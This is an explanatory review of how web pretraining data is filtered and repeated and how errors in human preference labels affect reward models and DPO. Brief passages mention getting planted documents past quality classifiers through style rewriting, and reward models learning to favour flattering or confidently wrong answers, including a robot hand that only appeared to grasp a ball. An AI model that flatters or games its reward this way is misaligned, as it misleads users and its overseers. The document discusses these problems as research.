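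Li, Zhou and colleagues loosened the standard filtering rules, which would have kept 33% of the 39.1 billion documents, and kept 87%. One standard rule rejects a page if fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter, which catches garbled text but also pages full of formulas. They lowered that threshold to 26%, relaxed two other rules and dropped five. Pages about mathematics, science and code skip the rules. A small model, trained on GPT-4o's judgements of 500,000 documents, then rejects any page that scores too low on writing, coherence, completeness or safety. In a test of this stage, the combined filter kept about twice as much text as rules alone and produced models that were about as good.

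The last removal stage targets pages that MinHash misses, such as salary calculators that differ only in the name of the state. Some clusters of these pages contain hundreds of thousands of pages. The pipeline represents each page's meaning as a list of numbers and looks for pages with nearly the same list. Technical pages that share a vocabulary can also have similar lists, so one match is not enough to remove a page. Even the closest match adds only 8 of the 10 points needed for removal. The researchers report that this lowered the false-positive rate among the closest matches from 37.5% to 28.0%, which is still high.

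Each document's score for the final sample is 60% quality and 40% diversity, with pages in crowded clusters counted as less diverse. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens averaged 48.1% over ten benchmarks with CuraWeb, compared with 46.3% with DCLM-Baseline and 44.3% with FineWeb-Edu. CuraWeb's lead over DCLM-Baseline was about the same after a trillion tokens.

Almost all of CuraWeb's average lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from four of the ten tests. CuraWeb scored 8.0 points higher on MMLU, 3.8 higher on a harder version of MMLU, and 4.5 and 2.0 higher on two sets of mathematics problems. On the other six tests, which cover reading, common sense and school science, its gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. CuraWeb therefore looks like a better source of knowledge and mathematics than DCLM-Baseline, and about equal to it for everything else the researchers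 tested.

### What the classifiers select

The web pages a classifier selects may not closely resemble the good examples used to build it. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They built classifiers from several sets of good examples, used each to select smaller and smaller shares of a web dataset, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the selections. The models usually answered more science questions correctly as the selection became stricter. If the selected pages increasingly resembled the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting the text of those examples. With most of the sets, they improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on the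 unfiltered web.

The explanation lies in what the classifier learns to calculate. A perfect one would give document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the document among the good examples and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on the ratio of the two. Suppose encyclopedia-style biographies make up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 0.5% and 0.05%. Biographies are four times as common among the good examples, but their ratio is only 2, compared with 10 for physics problems. A strict filter keeps the physics problems and drops the biographies.

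The classifier in effect filters the good examples too, because it gives little weight to those that resemble ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues split one set of good examples into tenths by score. As selection became stricter, models got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also closest to the science questions in the test. This could explain why they also found that training on the selected web pages sometimes worked better than training on the good examples themselves, even when there were enough good examples. Collecting more "good" text is therefore not always the best use of a developer's money.

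A classifier may also respond more to a page's style than to its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia, called Mixtral and Nemotron after the language models whose scores they imitate. Rewriting raised the average score from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu and by about 0.4 with the other two. Of the documents that originally scored 2 or lower, over 7% passed the threshold of 3 after rewriting with Mixtral as the classifier, 6% with FineWeb-Edu and 5% with Nemotron.

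Those shares matter because FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Changing the style of the rejected pages could increase the amount of text it keeps by more than half. It could also help someone get planted documents past the filter.

The rewriting test has a weakness, because a clear rewrite of a muddled page may be better training text. Other developers rewrite web pages in this style for that reason. The researchers also asked people to score 100 documents by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. This suggests that the problem comes partly from the scores used to train the classifiers. But the researchers had chosen documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

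### Leaked test questions

Many tests use the same format that these classifiers score highly. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among nearly 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked such questions highly. The classifier that Godey and colleagues trained for their own models, on scores for accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not rank them highly.

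If test questions have leaked onto the web, a filter that keeps the top 5% of pages and all of the leaked questions makes those questions 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, whose makers used the DCLM classifier, and 1% in the training data of its predecessor. Some of those matches are harmless, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear anywhere.

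However, leaked questions do not seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's high scores. When Li, Fang and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could find in it and trained another model, the MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. When they did the same for HellaSwag, the score rose from 77.9% to 78.4%. Their search could have missed reworded copies. Removing leaked questions also does not remove the advantage a model gets from practicing the test's format on many pages of questions and short answers.

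Godey and colleagues trained their own models on text chosen by a filter that does not favour that format. A language model acting as judge generally rated the text from these models above that of comparable models in both French and English, but Godey and colleagues' models scored lower on benchmarks. The filter may not be the only cause, since the researchers list several other training choices that could have lowered the scores.

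### Topics, dialects and languages

Selecting text for educational value changes the mix of topics in a dataset. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has more text than FineWeb on education, history and politics, and less on business, law, entertainment and travel. Li, Zhou and colleagues sorted 50 million documents from each of several datasets into 26 topics. The three largest topics made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu and 26.5% of CuraWeb. They also calculated each dataset's entropy, a measure of how evenly its documents are spread across topics. FineWeb-Edu's entropy was 3.73 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 13 topics. Common Crawl's was equivalent to about 22 topics, and DCLM-Baseline's and CuraWeb's to about 20. A strict classifier therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of topics much, and on this measure CuraWeb is no broader than DCLM-Baseline, which it was meant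 to improve on.

The evidence on dialects is less direct. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu predicted text from different sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code. The FineWeb model was better on Reddit, a collection of tweets in African American English, and forums known for abuse, such as 4chan. Educational filtering therefore left the model less familiar with the dialect, but these results don't show how many pages in that dialect the filter removed. Developers find it hard to undo this effect by loosening the filter because, as the 4chan result shows, that can bring back abuse along with informal speech.

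FineWeb and CuraWeb keep only pages that a classifier identifies as English, so a Spanish article about tigers is removed before its quality is scored. Developers who want a Spanish model need a separate pipeline, and many languages have too little good text to train a quality classifier. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) tried training a classifier on examples pooled from many languages. On Spanish tests, a model with a billion parameters averaged 36.4% without a classifier, 37.5% with one trained on Spanish and 38.6% with one trained on the pooled examples. The corresponding averages for Chinese were 40.2%, 41.9% and 42.4%.

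A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected better French training text than one trained on French, judging by average test scores. This is encouraging for languages with little text, but Turki and colleagues can't tell whether their classifiers recognise good content or only formatting that the good examples share across languages, such as Wikipedia's layout.

### Whether better scores justify the choice

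Builders of these filters can reply that resemblance, style and topic don't matter if the finished model is better. Controlled comparisons, which change only the data, largely support this. The gains from these filters are often far larger than those from rules, and small experiments predict large ones fairly well. Li, Fang and colleagues found that, across ten datasets, scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with scores at 6.9 billion. They also found that people's ratings of quality were of limited use for choosing training data, so human judgement is not an obvious alternative.

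How well test scores justify a filter depends on the tests, and most of them consist of exam questions or short puzzles. Penedo and colleagues set FineWeb-Edu's threshold at 3 as a compromise, because the thresholds that suited tests of knowledge and reasoning did not suit others such as HellaSwag. They might have chosen a different threshold if they had also tested writing in dialect, or advice about travel or contracts. High MMLU scores are a good reason to use FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline for a homework tutor, but a developer whose model has to understand social media posts would need to test each filter on such posts before choosing one.

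## When removing low-quality text stops helping

The comparisons that favour strict filters gave each model more filtered text than it could use, but a larger training run can need more than the filter leaves. A common rule, named after the language model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline has only 3.8 trillion, so a developer training such a model on it must either repeat the text more than five times or loosen the filter and accept worse text. The choice depends on how much a model still gains from seeing a good page again.

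### How much a repeated page is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on parts of C4 and fitted a formula that counts repeated text at a discount. If a dataset has U different tokens and training goes over it R more times after the first pass, then

effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The experiments put the constant R\* at about 15. The formula then gives these values:

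| Passes over the same text | Equivalent passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

The first few repeats are therefore almost free. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went over 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. (For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts text.)

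The formula also gives a rough test for a filter. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of the text, and the model trains on as many tokens as the unfiltered text contains. The model then makes ten passes over the filtered text, which are worth 7.8 times as much as one pass, so the filter helps if a filtered token is at least 1.3 times as useful as an unfiltered one. If the filter keeps one part in forty, a filtered token has to be 2.7 times as useful.

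Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested the first case with real filters in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb, and ten passes over it gave better test scores than one pass over RefinedWeb, provided the researchers also raised the weight decay. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, which makes memorising harder. In models with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling it raised the CORE score after ten passes from 48.9 to 52.3. Repeated text was still worse than new text of the same quality, since a single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text scored 55.0. Fang and colleagues expect that when text is much scarcer than compute, many passes over DCLM-Baseline would do worse than a few over RefinedWeb.

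Muennighoff's formula can't show such a reversal, because in it extra passes become worthless but never harmful. In practice the loss eventually rises again as the model memorises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens at full value and add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

penalty = P × R × N/U

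where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, which is bad news for strict filters, since the largest models need the most text. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of compute, Muennighoff's law recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. A fuller version of the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text better. Raising the weight decay to ten times its usual value cut P by about 70%.

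Good text doesn't seem to stay useful for more repetitions than ordinary text. Fang and colleagues found that repeating C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline gave similar diminishing returns, and Lovelace and colleagues found that models overfitted FineWeb-Edu after about as many passes as the less filtered FineWeb.

### Matching the filter to the training budget

If repeated examples lose value, the best filter for a short training run is too strict for a long one. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. From 128 million captioned images, they used a standard filter to keep the 10% whose captions fit best. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained on unfiltered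 data. After about 450 million, when the first model had seen each filtered image some 35 times, the model trained on unfiltered data became more accurate.

Their law describes a model's error after n examples as a × n^b + d, where b is negative and a more negative b means faster improvement. They estimated b as −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. Each repeat weakens b:

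b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the fourth-best. The law recommended keeping 10% of the data for runs of up to 100 million examples, 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and 30% beyond that.

Those thresholds don't carry over to language models. CLIP compares each image with many captions at once, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and developers routinely train it for 30 or 40 passes over the data. But Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found the same pattern in text. They mixed high-scoring web pages with unfiltered ones and varied how strictly they selected the high-scoring pages. The top 5% worked best up to about 5 billion training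 tokens, and the top 10% after that. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

Mixing also makes repetition less harmful. When Sedova and colleagues combined scarce German text with plentiful English text, the best number of passes over the German text rose to 15 to 20 in longer runs, because the model also kept receiving fresh English text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number depends mainly on the kind of text and is higher for text that is easier to predict. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose between a small, clean dataset and a large, dirty one.

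Very strict filters may cause problems besides scarcity. Gao's *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found that aggressive filtering lowered a GPT-like model's results on a wide range of tasks. The paper suggests that a quality score only approximates what the developer wants, so filtering more and more strictly by that score eventually does harm.

### "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering"

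In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which dataset gives the best model if compute is no constraint. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with enough compute eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion Common Crawl tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they varied the model size and training length and tuned the weight decay to find the lowest loss they could reach.

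They compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of itself:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 |

Training on the unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low and the best when there was enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on it than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The smallest model still did better with any of the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample.

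The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of texts written by a language model, so the test didn't favour unfiltered text. Models trained on raw web pages still predicted this cleaner text better than models trained on filtered pages did. Results on three sets of simple questions were noisier but roughly agreed. Unfiltered text's better result against 14 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline means little on its own, since that dataset is tiny, but unfiltered text also did better when the researchers used 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

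Larger unfiltered samples took far more training to beat RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. The largest sample, 15 times the size of the smallest, therefore needed about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million parameters overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

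### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues added junk text to the training data to test how much a model can tolerate. One kind was random sequences drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was extra web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

Random strings and shuffled pages both harmed the smallest model. The gap between models trained with and without random strings closed as the models grew. After about 11 billion training tokens, models with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest dose. At that dose, the loss was still falling when training stopped at 100 billion tokens.

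The shuffled pages still had some value because they came from outside the original sample and contained new information. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together. The random strings are a better test of worthless text, and the main finding is that large models lose little from training on them. A small amount even helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorising.

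### Why a larger model can tolerate bad text

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text with components that don't interfere with those for good text, while a small model has to share the same components between them. They illustrate this with a much simpler model, which turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying it by a matrix. The matrix has rank r, which means it can combine its inputs in only r independent ways. The data come from several tasks, each of which needs one combination, and the inputs for different tasks don't overlap. The lowest possible average error is then

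σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

In the simplest case, each σ² is the error from ignoring one task, ordered from largest to smallest. The model learns the r most important tasks, and the rest add to its error.

Suppose 60% of a dataset is scrambled pages, 30% is lists of keywords and 10% is proper articles, and failing to learn any of the three adds the same error per example. The values of σ² are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A rank-2 model minimizes its error by learning the two kinds of junk, which leaves an error of 0.1, all of it on the articles. A developer can fix this by filtering out the junk, after which rank 1 is enough, or by raising the rank to 3.

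In one experiment that supports this account, adding shuffled pages improved predictions over a whole document but not for its first word, when nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled. Still, the researchers offer the matrix model as an explanation after the fact. It assumes unlimited data and inputs that a model can separate perfectly, but real web pages are rarely so distinct.

### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

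Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They made the estimate twice, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then four passes over the pool. Each time, they worked out the pool size at which their models would do equally well on the whole pool and on RefinedWeb, then extended the trend to 240 trillion tokens. Both trends fitted the data closely and gave nearly the same answer.

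The agreement between the two methods is weaker support for the estimate than it appears, because they imply very different training runs. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 10³⁰ operations the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over the pool, while the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes. The estimate also extends a trend measured over a 15-fold range of pool sizes by a further factor of 24,000.

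Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, reaching 2,000 times Grok 4's compute would take nearly five years. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the required compute. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited.

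Small pools reach the break-even point at a much lower compute budget. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. A developer working in such a language may already have enough compute to do better with a looser filter, although Mohri and colleagues tested only English.

Duplicates could also change the estimate, because they are more common in a full crawl than in a small sample. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much raw data. In the experiments in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens. At the most harmful number of repeats, the largest model did only as well as one trained with two-thirds of the compute and no repeats.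 Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their samples were too small to confirm this.

They also didn't test several common features of current training:

- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable and need more careful choice of data.
- Later training stages, such as fine-tuning, could respond differently to what a model learned from unfiltered text.
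- Developers often give good text more weight or save it for the end of pretraining, while these experiments treated all text alike.
- The pool dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text, so the results don't show how a model would cope with today's web.

### False text that looks reliable

A false statement in a well-written article is harder to distinguish from ordinary writing than random strings or shuffled pages are. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. A larger model couldn't keep the true and false versions apart, because both begin with the same words. This shared opening breaks the condition in the matrix example that inputs for different tasks don't overlap. More data only strengthens the mistake, as with the night-time tigers labelled "cheetah".

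The researchers also analyse when a filter would help. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training text. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is therefore the share of the remaining relevant text that is true, so the filter helps only if it keeps a larger fraction of the true text than of the false text.

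Suppose 90% of the relevant pages correctly name Paris and 10% wrongly name Copenhagen. A fact-checking filter that accepts 90% of the true pages and 10% of the false ones raises the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 99%. A quality classifier that scores only the writing leaves it at 90% if both kinds of page are equally well written. But if the classifier accepts half of the false pages because they are polished articles, and only a tenth of the true ones because they are mostly forum posts, the probability falls to 64%. Quality filters are therefore a poor defence against convincing falsehoods, though the falsehoods are still harmful if the filters are removed.

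Unfiltered text did well in these experiments partly because such falsehoods seem to be uncommon in Common Crawl. Mohri and colleagues searched it for pages relevant to MMLU questions in four subjects and had the language model GPT-5 mini judge them. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. But these were academic subjects, chosen partly because their rare keywords make them easy to search for, and the ratio could be much worse for health advice or politics.

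Average loss can also hide topics on which most of the text is wrong. A model may encounter a phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy" mainly on pages that treat it as real, but a few thousand such pages would barely affect its average loss on C4 or FineWeb-Edu. A developer who used that loss to decide whether to drop a filter would miss the error.

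## Errors in human preference data

To turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, developers usually show annotators two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a reward model on many such choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the annotators' mistakes affect the scores, this training rewards the language model for answers that people were wrong to prefer.

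### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 53 words long and the other 356. If a reward model scores the short answer 1.5 and the long one 0.1, the gap of 1.4 means it predicts that 80% of annotators will prefer the short answer. Its loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, when an annotator picks the short answer, and −ln(0.2), or 1.61, when an annotator picks the long one. Each choice of the long answer also narrows the gap four times as strongly as a choice of the short one widens it. With many annotators, the gap therefore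 settles where the predicted probability of each answer matches the share of annotators who chose it.

If some judgements are flipped at random, the shares move towards 50% and the gap shrinks:

| Share who really prefer A | Gap with no flips | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

When 20% of preference labels are flipped, the better answer still scores higher, but the largest gaps between scores shrink the most. An answer that 99% of people reject scores only slightly worse than one that 90% reject. Training a language model on these scores therefore penalizes dangerous answers only slightly more than dull ones.

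Accuracy tests can miss this shrinkage because they measure only which answer scores higher. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test, from 84.3% to 75.7%.

### How often people agree

OpenAI measured agreement on annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and measured it again for InstructGPT, an early assistant, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic, which had not selected its crowdworkers for agreement, reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The later benchmarks *HREF* (2024) and *RMB* (2024) also measured agreement.

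| Data | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Annotators with one another | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, one subset | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, same subset | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators with one another | 72.6% |
| Anthropic's conversations | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| HREF, average of 11 kinds of task | Annotators with one another | 67.0% |
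| RMB, helpfulness | Annotators with one another | 70% |
| RMB, harmlessness | Annotators with one another | 86% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and each person independently found it with probability a, two people would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72% would then mean each person is right about 83% of the time, and agreement of 63% would mean about 75%.

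But agreement would also be 72% if nobody made a mistake and five in six people preferred the same answer. Developers can't tell errors from differences of taste by agreement rates alone, so they need other evidence to decide which judgements to correct.

### Errors, tastes and shared preferences

One way to separate errors from differences between people is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first rated one answer "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%). Differences between people can't explain these reversals. Some probably came from carelessness and others from near-ties, but the sample is too small to show how common either is.

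Other errors come from annotators who can't tell which answer is right. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated chatbot answers, and OpenAI's o3 model matched their average rating better than individual workers matched the average of the others. Where o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to side with o3, and suggested that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices between recordings of a simulated robot hand contradicted the task's true reward in 55% of cases in one dataset and 60% in another.

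Differences of taste are common too. Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair, and found that annotators clearly disagreed about 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. In samples of these disagreements that they examined by hand, 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2 involved how long the answer should be, 20% and 32% its format, and 20% and 22% an unclear request, while only 14% and 24% involved errors in the answers. (One disagreement could have several causes.) In one case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself as a robust server and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are reasonable readings of the request.

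Errors that annotators agree on may be the most harmful. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, or an answer that flatters them, agreement will be high and the reward model will learn to favor those answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. Instructions to annotators can help counter some of these preferences. For example, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful.

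As with ordinary labels, majority voting works well only against independent mistakes. On some of the Reddit summaries, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, made independent mistakes 17% of the time, we would expect a similar figure, 78%. But the calculation gives the same result if nobody is mistaken and five people in six simply prefer one summary, in which case the vote corrects nothing and removes the sixth person's opinion.

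Majority voting exaggerates preferences that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 65% of people prefer the longer one. A reward model trained on individual choices learns to score the longer answer 0.62 higher. A majority of nine annotators picks the longer answer 83% of the time, so a model trained on majority choices learns to score it 1.57 higher.

### Agreement thresholds and expert review

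A developer can keep only the judgements that people are confident about or agree on, but this can remove useful data. The researchers who collected the Reddit summaries found that a reward model learned less from low-confidence judgements than from confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

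In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three language models judged pairs of grammar corrections, and the researchers kept the pairs on which all three agreed. Where human annotators reached a consensus, it matched the models' choice for 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The models' choices were less accurate on the discarded pairs, but probably still right more often than wrong. The test covered only 50 pairs of each kind, so the true agreement rate for discarded pairs could easily be 50%, the level expected by chance.

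Better questions can prevent some disagreement among annotators. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately instead of choosing the better answer overall. Agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, perhaps because annotators no longer had to weigh one against the other.

More careful review can also make a large difference. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added pairs that people had checked in three different ways:

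| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have code run before deciding. The first gain, 0.4 points, is probably noise, since the three batches of pairs gave scores up to 0.6 points apart even before anyone checked the pairs. The last gain is much too large to be noise, which suggests that giving annotators time and tools can matter more than adding another human opinion.

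### Re-judging by models

Human review on this scale is expensive, so Liu and colleagues used it to guide language models. Over eight rounds, they found the pairs that their reward model got wrong, collected similar pairs, and had language models judge them after seeing related examples that people had checked. They then applied the resulting reward models to a much larger collection. A pair could pass without further labelling if its label matched the judgment of a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and that of either the language models or the best reward model so far. They kept 26 million of 40 million pairs.

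Language models were much less useful as filters without human examples. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human filtering. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs added another 0.9. Training on 12 million more unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

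These benchmarks test the reward model, and a better reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training language models on the cleaned data and having another reward model score their answers. They cleaned the data by asking GPT-4o, or a committee of six public reward models, which pairs had the wrong answer marked as better. They then either dropped the disputed pairs or flipped them. Higher scores are better:

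| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Drop pairs GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Flip pairs GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Drop pairs most of the committee disputes | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip pairs most of the committee disputes | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
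| Drop pairs the whole committee disputes | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Dropping pairs that most of the committee disputed gave the best score on all four datasets, but the scores came from a reward model that may favour the same kinds of answers as the committee. GPT-4o also compared the trained models' answers with those of a model trained on uncleaned data. In that comparison, a method that kept the 6,000 most complex prompts without checking the human judgements did best on two of the datasets.

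In the last row, for PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee disputes halved the score, but removing the pairs that most of it disputes raised the score by a third, even though the second set includes the first. Label quality alone can't easily explain this, so chance or the training settings may account for some of the other differences too.

Flipping usually did harm, but Liu and colleagues found that it helped. When they added flipped pairs from their discarded pool to the 26 million, their best model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. One likely reason is that more of their rejected labels were wrong, since flipping reduces errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Yeh and Li's results fit this explanation. Flipping the committee's disputed pairs helped on Anthropic's data, where agreement was poor, and did the most harm on PKU-SafeRLHF. *Optimal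 Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the judgements in Anthropic's data and 1.4% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF are wrong, though such estimates depend on what counts as the right answer.

### Losses that allow for noise

Developers can also leave the data alone and change the training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt it to a known share ε of flipped judgements, with the same correction as for ordinary labels:

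robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(A preferred) − ε × loss(B preferred)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here A is the answer that the annotator chose. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of judgements flipped. The bound is 1.7 times as large with 20% of judgements flipped as with none, and 5 times as large with 40%. The researchers report that the method withstood noise better than ordinary DPO on film reviews and Anthropic's data.

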